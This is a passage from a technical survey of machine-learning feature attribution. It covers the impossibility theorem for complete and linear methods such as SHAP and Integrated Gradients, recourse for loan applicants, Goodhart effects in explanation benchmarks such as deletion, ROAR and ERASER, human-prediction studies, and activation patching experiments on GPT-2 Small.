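Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the problem affects every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear, in their sense, if for any model of the form f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … it gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Gradients and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

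The theorem treats the user as running a statistical test of how the output responds when one feature varies within a distance δ of its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the attribution and chooses between the two hypotheses by some rule, which may be randomized.

Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the rule chooses the alternative when that is true. Each is a worst case, meaning the lowest such probability among all the models that fit the hypothesis. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the attribution and chooses the alternative with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The theorem states that for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

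specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single record outside the range is enough. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes models that follow either hypothesis inside the range and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition because networks with the common ReLU units are made of straight-line pieces.

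The proof keeps the model's behaviour near x fixed and changes the model further away to give the attribution any chosen value. Suppose again that x = 0.1 and the data are spread evenly from −1 to 1. With δ = 0.2, the range of interest is −0.1 to 0.3. One model returns x in this range and another returns −x. Both are flat to the left of the range and have slope β to the right of it. The average output of the rising model is then 0.08 + 0.1225β, and its attribution is 0.1 minus that, or 0.02 − 0.1225β. The falling model's attribution is −0.02 − 0.1225β, so a suitable β can give either model any attribution.

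| Output between −0.1 and 0.3 | Slope beyond 0.3 | Attribution at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises (x) | 0.16 | 0 |
| Falls (−x) | −0.16 | 0 |
| Rises (x) | −8 | 1 |
| Falls (−x) | −8.33 | 1 |

A user who sees an attribution of 1 can't tell which of the last two models produced it. If the rule chooses "falls" with probability h when the attribution is 1, its sensitivity is at most h and its specificity at most 1 − h, which gives the bound.

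Completeness matters because it makes the attribution depend on the average output over all the data, including records far from the person. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, since the other features may have no effect on the output.

When two features were always equal, the models with conflicting attributions gave the same output for every real record. Here, the rising and falling models give different outputs for real records, and running them at 0.1 and 0.2 would tell them apart. Filling in missing features more realistically therefore can't solve this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues leave conditional Shapley values to future work, but these equal the marginal ones when features are independent, so the theorem covers them in that case.

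### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. For recourse, where the user only wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, the null hypothesis is that the average output is higher between xⱼ and xⱼ + δ than between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ. For spurious features, such as the brightness of the pixels in a hospital's watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays at 0 as the feature moves from xⱼ to xⱼ + δ, and the alternative is that it reaches at least ε somewhere in that range. The bound holds even for these easy versions of the two tasks. A real applicant also needs to know how far to move a feature and whether the change is feasible.

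In the main practical example, Liu and colleagues studied which eligibility criteria lung cancer trials could relax. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*, the Shapley value of a criterion was the average change in the hazard ratio from adding it to every possible combination of the others. Bilodeau and colleagues object that the study took a value near zero to mean no effect, an inference that is not guaranteed to be more reliable than guessing.

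The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because it requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a criterion is either in force or not. The inference is still unsafe, because effects can cancel out. If a criterion lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 when used alone and raises it by 0.1 when added to a second criterion, its Shapley value is 0. But the study's practical conclusion doesn't depend only on this inference. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and changed the hazard ratio by only 0.05. That result describes the relaxed criteria directly, so it doesn't depend on how the individual Shapley values are interpreted.

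Scientists also average the size of a feature's Shapley values over all records and discard features with small averages. Even though this uses many attributions instead of one, it can discard a feature that affects the model's outputs. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model in which a feature has a marginal Shapley value of 0 for every real record and still affects the outputs for those records. Their data lie on a ring, and they choose the model's outputs off the ring so that the feature's contributions cancel out.

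Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that if a feature's Shapley value is 0 for every combination of individually possible feature values, the model doesn't use the feature on any of those combinations. They therefore recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing Shapley values, and show that a small average value then means that removing the feature has little effect. The shuffling is meant to include unrealistic records, such as pregnant men, so the procedure can keep features that make no difference in practice, such as x₁ and x₂ in the model x₁ − x₂ when the two are always equal.

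### Does the worst case matter?

Even quite tame models can share an attribution and behave differently. The first two models in the table have slopes that never exceed 1 in size, and they have the same attribution although one rises where the other falls. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof still works if every model in the class has limited steepness. A user therefore can't reasonably ignore the theorem on the grounds that only bizarre models cause trouble. But because it covers every model that a network could represent, it may still reveal little about the models that training produces.

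They also examine a family of models too simple for the theorem to apply, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is na − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/n. Suppose that the feature averages 0 and that m, the average of xⁿ, is between 1/2 and 1. The attribution is then a(1 − m) − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds 1/(1 − m), a number greater than 2. When a is between 1/n and 1/(1 − m), a small increase in x raises the output, but the attribution is negative. This range always includes the values from 0.5 to 2, so the sign is misleading at least 28.6% of the time.

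However, only the sign is misleading here. A user could work out a from the attribution and then calculate the slope, but only if they already knew the form of the model and the values of n and m. With n = 2 and m = 0.75, for example, an attribution of −0.75 means that a = 1 and the slope is +1.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained models on five tables of data (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three sets of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They found the true answers by running each network on 20 copies of each example with one feature changed by up to 10% of its range in either direction. For recourse, the true answer was whether the output was higher on average when the feature was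 higher. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied unusually strongly.

They then predicted these answers from the attributions, using sign and size for recourse and only size for spurious features. They tried 40 cut-offs to plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows correct detections against false alarms. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to it in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the input) sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to chance, but these tests measured single pixels, which users seldom want to know about.

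The recourse results are weaker evidence against attributions than they seem. Even for a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value has the opposite sign from its coefficient when the feature is below its average, so a test that uses the sign alone would do little better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues exempt linear models from their criticism, but recovering a coefficient requires dividing the Shapley value by the feature's distance from its average, and the test didn't include that step.

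This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. Every value is at or above the minimum, so the attribution has the same sign as the average slope along the path. The test still reflects how people use attributions, as the readers of Alex's credit chart showed. The results for spurious features don't depend on signs.

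Even when a model is linear, attributions don't show many rejected loan applicants a single feature they could change to get approved. Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is linear apart from a final rescaling, on 5,842 records of home equity loans. For each rejected applicant, they listed the four features with the highest SHAP scores. In 77.3% of cases, the applicant could not have gained approval by changing only one of those features. With LIME, the figure was 92.7%.

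Much of this was unavoidable. For 22.2% of the rejected applicants, no permitted change would have led to approval, and another 36.8% had to change at least two features. The remaining 41.0% could have succeeded by changing one feature, but only 22.7% of the SHAP lists included such a feature. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raised that share to 29.7%. Knowing which way each feature moves the score isn't enough if the applicant can't move the score past the threshold.

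*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined features extracted from a language model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking down a network's internal activity. It compared the features' attributions with the effects of altering those features directly. Most of the apparent associations between the two disappeared after statistical correction. Attributions for individual inputs kept some advantage in predicting the direction of an effect, but averaging across inputs removed it. Attribution methods could also agree with one another without matching the measured effects, so agreement between SHAP and Integrated Gradients is not a substitute for an experiment.

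### How much the user already knows

Bilodeau and colleagues published their theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The most direct follow-up is *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025). They represent what the user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, as a class of possible functions. The prediction for one person rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, it can exclude some combination of outputs that the prediction alone would allow.

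By this definition, marginal Shapley values are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth. A person's attribution depends on the overall average and on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can isolate any other inputs in tiny regions and assign them any outputs without changing the attribution. This holds even when every combination of features can occur. Seeing any finite number of attributions doesn't help either.

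If the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, the attributions become informative. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that being informative is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. The condition is weak, since excluding one combination of outputs is enough to meet it. Their proof for trees of depth K uses a sample of about 2ᴷ inputs, which is more than a million when K is 20. The negative result is also extreme, because few users think their model might be an arbitrarily deep tree. The two results support the lesson of the polynomial example, that what a user can learn from an attribution depends on what they already know about the model.

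Gradients can also fail to show what to change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can fail even then. But how small the changes must be depends on the model. Günther and colleagues find gradients uninformative even for functions of limited steepness, because the slope can change immediately beyond the person's record. Gradients become informative if the user knows a limit on how quickly the slope changes. Günther and colleagues consider explanations reasonable for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional mistake does little harm, but not for decisions that require people to rely on them.

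An attribution designed for recourse has a different problem. Suppose a lender using the model x² approves anyone whose output is at least 0.25, and applicants can change x by at most 0.5. Someone at 0.01 can succeed only by raising x, and someone at −0.01 only by lowering it, so the attribution should be positive for the first and negative for the second. If it changes smoothly between them, it must pass through zero, and some applicant who could succeed gets no advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no single attribution method can in general both give useful directions and respond only slightly to small changes in the input. A method could instead return a set of attributions, which could tell an applicant at 0 that either direction works. This failure occurs where the right direction switches,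 unlike the one Bilodeau and colleagues describe, which can occur at any input.

Some developers have responded to the theorem by giving up completeness and linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites it as a main reason why its method for finding the relevant parts of large inputs has neither property. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this method, but that doesn't show that the method predicts a model's behaviour any better.

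*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features largely duplicate each other, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. This is because equally good models can rely on different features. The separate theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues applies to a single fixed model and doesn't require duplicated features.

### Running the model on the changed input

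In the x² example, running the model twice answers the question, since f(0.1) = 0.01 and f(0.2) = 0.04. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. Users first state exactly what they want to know about the model's behaviour near an input, and can then run the model there.

For spurious features, they calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose that the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user tries n random values of the feature between its current value and δ above it, and concludes that the model is sensitive to the feature if any output exceeds 0. If the output is always 0, the test never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. If the output reaches ε somewhere, it must also be above 0 for a distance of ε/L on either side. Each random value lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), so

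sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a feature change of up to 5% and an output change of 1%, each run has a 0.4 probability of detecting the effect. Five runs detect it 92% of the time.

Testing features jointly takes many more runs. With p features, the probability for each run is (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ, because the random values must all fall in the right range at once. For ten watermark pixels this is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the test needs roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity of about 90%. Testing the ten pixels one at a time would take only 50 runs, but it could miss a model that responds only when several pixels change together. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no other way of choosing the runs can do much better in the worst case, though a method suited to a particular kind of model might.

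The formula is slightly optimistic because it applies only when the output peaks well inside the range. If the peak is at the end, only one side of the stretch is available, so the probability for each run falls to 0.2. A single feature then needs 11 runs instead of five. With ten features and a peak in the corner, the probability is 0.2¹⁰, and a sensitivity of 90% requires more than 22 million runs. The user also has to know L, which is rarely obvious for a neural network.

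For recourse, the search is easier because applicants can make only certain changes. Cheon and colleagues define a feature's responsiveness score as the share of permitted changes to that feature that would lead to approval. Their example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or zero would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always work, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

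A score doesn't show which changes to a feature would work. In one dataset, a rejected applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% or at anything below 50.4%, but not at 55%. An applicant who knew only that credit use was a responsive feature might reduce it to 55% and be rejected again.

*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) favours recommending a specific change and stating what the model's output would be after it. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer what the premium would be with a tracking device. If the customer knows what the device costs and chooses only between installing it and doing nothing, the recommendation can't leave them worse off. An explanation that lets customers work out changes for themselves is safe only if it never exaggerates the benefit. If it suggests that the device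 saves 200 when it saves 50, a customer might pay 100 for it. The paper points out that SHAP and LIME have no built-in protection against such exaggeration.

An attribution can be useful again once the alternative is specific. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) takes the difference between the model's outputs for a person's current record and for a chosen alternative, and divides it among the features that change, using only inputs between the two. For the move from 0.1 to 0.2 in the x² model, x gets +0.03, which has the right sign because the comparison is now the one the person cares about.

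Running the model directly doesn't guarantee that the inputs are realistic. Randomly altering ten pixels of an X-ray produces an image that no scanner would, and the model's output for it may have no medical meaning. A lender, by contrast, will use its model to decide on whatever record an applicant submits, even if no earlier applicant had one like it. For applicants, the question is whether they can bring about the changed record. Cheon and colleagues account for this by including the side effects of a change. An applicant who waits to build up a longer account history also gets older, so the model has to run on a record with both changes.

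## When explanation scores become targets

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy used for it. Most of the failures described so far involve no optimization, so they are not Goodhart effects. For the model x², the attribution at 0.1 is negative even though raising x from there raises the output. This misleads readers even if nobody has tried to improve or exploit the attribution. In the worst case that Bilodeau and colleagues consider, the attribution was no better than a guess from the start, so there was no relationship to collapse.

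Goodhart's law fits benchmark scores for explanations much better than it fits the attributions themselves. A benchmark score is a single number that researchers try to raise, whereas no one wants to make every number in an attribution as large as possible. Researchers publish new attribution methods with tables of faithfulness scores, and a method that tops the table looks like progress.

### Four variants and their counterparts

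Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship between a score and true quality can break down. The regressional variant requires only selection and noise. Suppose a method's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, the top-scoring method's true quality is then only half as far above the mean as its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Testing many attribution methods and keeping the one with the highest score creates the same problem.

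Targeting explanation scores is a mild problem as long as higher scores still go with better explanations. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this depends on how common extreme scoring errors are compared with extreme quality. If they are common enough, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scorers, so selecting more strictly by score yields worse explanations.

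In the extremal variant, selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Someone who searches for the highlighted words with the highest score may end up with text fragments to which the model responds oddly. The marginal Shapley value also relies on the model's extrapolation to odd inputs, such as pregnant men, but it does so even when nobody is selecting for a high score.

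An earlier example illustrates the causal variant, which requires someone to intervene. When x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model is x₁, the conditional rule gives x₂ a credit of 1/4 at (1, 1). x₂ predicts the output perfectly until an applicant changes x₂ alone, which does not change the output.

The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with different goals. A lender that expects a regulator to read its attributions may prefer a model whose attributions look harmless. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire in this variant, as in the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and led people to breed them. Leaderboards create a similar incentive, since entrants want a higher rank while the organisers want better explanations.

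None of the four variants covers the x² example. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use, and that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what the original law was about. On that view, a benchmark winner that disappoints is just an ordinary case of selecting on a noisy measurement.

### Scoring by deletion

Researchers usually measure the faithfulness of an image explanation by deleting pixels. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with a baseline such as grey, run the model, replace the next batch, and plot the output as the image disappears. A smaller area under this deletion curve is better because it means the output fell faster. The insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency metrics apply the same idea to words.

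However, the output can fall because the altered image is strange. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a dog under a blue sky a "dog" score of 0.9. Its training images contained no grey patches, and the first patch lowers the score by 0.5 wherever it is placed. Covering the dog lowers the score by another 0.1. If an explanation ranks the dog first, the score drops to 0.3 when the dog is covered and stays there when the sky is covered too. If it ranks the sky first, the score drops to 0.4 and then to 0.3. Both curves fall steeply, although the sky contributed nothing to the original score.

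Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of Hooker and Mentch.) Their network correctly classified 76.68% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch on images altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the information needed, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

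The test result also depends on what replaces a deleted pixel. If this baseline is grey, deleting a pixel that was already grey changes nothing, so the pixel counts as unimportant. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the baseline.

Other scores share infidelity's bias towards methods that resemble the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that Value Zeroing, which computes attributions by setting features to zero, should in theory get the best possible deletion score if the test measures changes in probability. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations test faithfulness by checking for completeness, so every complete method passes automatically. In Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which compares nine methods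 on handwritten digits, Greedy-AS had the best score on a robustness test and the worst on deletion. Fel's explanation for the good result is that Greedy-AS and the robustness test use the same algorithm to search for damaging changes.

### Retraining and masked training

Hooker and colleagues proposed a check called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what is left and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of the image did much better, but SmoothGrad, which simply averages them, did not.

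Hooker and colleagues designed a smaller test to show why retraining is necessary. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the outcome, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted features in this order, so a terrible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had deleted all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total.

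Another reading of this result is that the original model does rely on the 12 uninformative features. All 16 features contained the same source of noise, and a linear model can use those 12 to subtract it from the other four, just as the blood pressure model uses age. Deleting them therefore hurts the original model, although a new model can work without them. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining, here as with importance scores, tests a different model and can miss features that duplicate each other.

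ROAR became a popular benchmark, but it turned out to favor attributions with certain shapes. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two independent coin flips, X₁ and X₂, and an outcome equal to X₁. An explainer names X₁ half the time and X₂ half the time, depending on the model. After the named feature is deleted, a retrained model can still be right 75% of the time. If the explainer instead always names X₁, whatever the model, accuracy falls to 50%. That is a better ROAR score, even though the explanation now contains no information about the model.

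Real images show the same weakness. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues deleted half of each image at random, without using the model, and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they deleted scattered pixels and 28% when they deleted one solid rectangle. They then blurred the maps produced by real attribution methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark, in 78 of 81. A better ROAR score is therefore not in itself evidence that a map contains more information about the model. The blurred maps aren't necessarily worse explanations, since smoothing may remove noise that would distract a reader.

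Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with Hooker and colleagues about what is wrong with deletion. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the fall in confidence. The problem, in their view, is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask symbol. The model never saw that symbol during this training, so its output depends largely on its random starting point and the designer's settings. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", borrowing the idea from Jacovi and Goldberg.

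Their solution is to show the model masked inputs during training. Each batch contains the original texts and a copy of each with most of its words randomly masked, under the same label. Across six datasets, this reduced accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much less sensitive to masking. Unlike ROAR, the method lets a developer test individual explanations of the model that will actually be used. It doesn't help an auditor examining a model that someone else has already trained. The model's behaviour on masked text also depends on the decision to give every masked copy the full text's label, even if the remaining words no longer support it.

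### High scores without better explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) asked how far they could raise the ERASER scores without improving the explanations. They changed how the models behaved on masked text but kept the predictions and highlighted words for the original test texts the same. They define sufficiency so that higher scores are better, and the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't exceed 1. The table gives their results for film reviews.

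| Source of the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sum of both scores before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average sum rose from 0.05 to 0.88, and with LIME it reached the maximum of 1. Random highlights on an altered model scored higher than any method on an unaltered one. This is possible because masked texts are recognisably different from real ones, so a model's behaviour on them can change freely without affecting its predictions on real texts.

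Training on masked text doesn't remove this freedom. EVAL-X, the second benchmark that Hsia and colleagues examined, uses a separate evaluator model trained on randomly masked text. The evaluator receives only the highlighted words and has to predict the correct label. This is meant to expose explanations that only encode the verdict, for example by highlighting a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues produced highlights that depended on the model only through its predicted label. With ten words highlighted, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, against 92.5% for the original classifier, which was close enough to pass. With 100 words, the gap almost vanished. The evaluator had been trained only on random selections of words, and these selections weren't random.

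A developer can also change the attributions themselves while the model's predictions on real data stay the same, as earlier examples showed. An auditor who sees only the attributions therefore can't tell whether a low value for race reflects the model's behaviour on real applicants or on inputs that no applicant will ever submit. The auditor also needs the model's outputs for real records.

Hsia and colleagues consider it fair to optimize a benchmark. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision, and they think a good benchmark should reward effort in that way. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, reason that if the area under the deletion and insertion curves is a desirable property, the principled approach is to maximize it directly. They train a second network to produce attributions with the largest possible area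 under the insertion curve and leave the model being explained unchanged.

Even a perfect optimizer may not find a ranking that gives the best set of features at every size, because a ranking can only add to the features already restored. Take the model 0.3x₃ + 0.7x₁x₂ at (1, 1, 1), with absent features set to 0. The best single feature is x₃, which gives 0.3, but the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which gives 0.7. A ranking that starts with x₃ can't have x₁ and x₂ as its first two features. Møller and colleagues show that the ranking with the largest area gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. This condition fails here because the best pair doesn't include x₃.

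They report that their attributions also do well on measures they did not optimize, including stability under small changes to the input, and that they pass a test that randomizes the model's weights. This is evidence against a general collapse, but it concerns only the relationship between attributions and models. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimizes the insertion curve and then examines the network's internal computation. It warns that a network can be highly confident about completely black inputs, so a high insertion score doesn't guarantee that the restored pixels work as they did in the original image.

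### Scores and usefulness

The clearest sign of a score losing its value in use comes from the HotpotQA leaderboard for question answering. Systems answer a question from Wikipedia passages and pick out the sentences that support the answer. The leaderboard ranks them by how well both the answers and the sentences match human annotations. It doesn't evaluate feature attributions or measure faithfulness to a model.

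For *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) recruited 75 people to judge ten real systems and five artificial ones. Each person saw 25 questions answered by a single system and rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most of the rank correlations between automatic scores and human judgements were below 0.5. Scores for the answers tracked people's ratings of correctness, but the score used to rank systems on the leaderboard did not group with any of the human ratings in a statistical analysis.

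Schuff and colleagues also calculated the correlations within a moving 12-month window of submissions. The correlations between the leaderboard score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low, and in some cases negative. Goodhart's law predicts this pattern as developers start building systems for the score. But the evidence is thin because there were only ten real systems, and newer systems may have differed from older ones in other ways.

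Ratings are themselves a proxy for usefulness. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated one decision-support system as more helpful but performed better with another. A stricter test is whether an explanation helps people predict what a model will do. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test with 1,150 online participants, and Fel's thesis builds on the results.

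In each of three sessions, participants studied five images together with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps from one attribution method. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without heat maps, so a map that only revealed the prediction for its own image did not help. One group got no explanations, and a control group got maps of visually striking areas that did not depend on the model. After screening, each of the three tasks had about 240 participants, or 30 per group.

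The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart. In the third, participants had to predict the mistakes of a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows each group's accuracy in predicting the model's output, divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

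| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attributions clearly helped in two of the three tasks. By the last session of the husky task, people who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, predicted the model's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. A map that highlights the snow is enough to reveal that kind of bias. Plain gradients were the best method for one task but among the weakest for another, and no method helped in the fox task.

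Across the three tasks, Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relationship between a method's deletion score and its usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had the highest scores. Six methods and three tasks are too few to establish that faithfulness harms usefulness. The deletion score also has the flaws described above, so the comparison can't show whether faithful explanations don't help people or the score doesn't identify them correctly.

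The complexity of the heat maps didn't explain the failure with the foxes either. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. The more alike they looked, the less the maps helped, and for the foxes they looked very alike. Fel suggests that attributions show where a network's evidence is but not what that evidence is. Someone who learns that the network relied on a fox's ears still doesn't know whether it responded to their shape, size or colour.

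## The same gap in experiments on a network's internal states

Researchers also experiment on a network's internal states to find out what it responds to. A language model turns each word of its input into a long list of numbers and revises the lists in a series of layers. The numbers at any one stage are an internal state. Many researchers think a concept such as "plural" corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, meaning a particular weighted combination of them.

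Activation patching is the usual way to test such ideas. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the state of one component, then runs the model on the second prompt but overwrites that component's state with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the researcher infers that the component helps the model recall where landmarks are.

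A patch can also replace only part of a state. Let h₁ and h₂ be the component's states in the two runs, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

patched state = h₂ + (h₁·v − h₂·v) v

The state now has the first run's value along v and keeps the second run's values in every direction perpendicular to v. If the answer changes as expected, the researcher infers that v carries the concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, trains v so that patching along it produces the desired answers as reliably as possible.

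A patched state combines part of one run with the rest of another, much as marginal Shapley values combine one applicant's income with another's debts. There may be no input that produces the combination, and training does little to constrain how the network responds to it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple proof that patching can produce a state outside the natural range. If the states for one class fill a disc of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of the state at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of the state at the top gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the axes avoids this, because it contains every combination of its coordinates' values.

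### A route that neither run used

Makelov and colleagues show how a patch can produce the expected answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen with two perpendicular directions, u and w. The two runs differ along u, but nothing later in the network depends on u, so it is disconnected. The output depends on w, but w has the same value in both runs, so it is dormant. Patching along either direction alone leaves the output unchanged.

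Now patch along their normalised sum, v = (u + w)/√2. If the runs differ by c along u, they differ by c/√2 along v, and the patch adds

(c/√2) v = (c/2) u + (c/2) w

The change along u doesn't affect the output. But the state has also moved by c/2 along w, where the two runs were identical, and this movement changes the output.

Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and returns twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. The inputs 5 and 1 give the states (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Copying the third number from the first run into the second gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. Both patches make the network behave as if the input were 5, but the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output only through the second number, which is 0 for every real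 input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for such a direction in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model has to complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. According to earlier research by Kevin Wang and others, components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and components in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. A block of 3,072 neurons (an MLP) in layer 8 lies between these two groups and contributes almost nothing to the task. The block outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state are disconnected from its output.

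They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, first in this block and then in the model's main state after layer 8. The main state is the running total to which every component adds its output. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and wording. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, as a share of the original preference. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

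| What the patch replaced | Block in layer 8 | Main state after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

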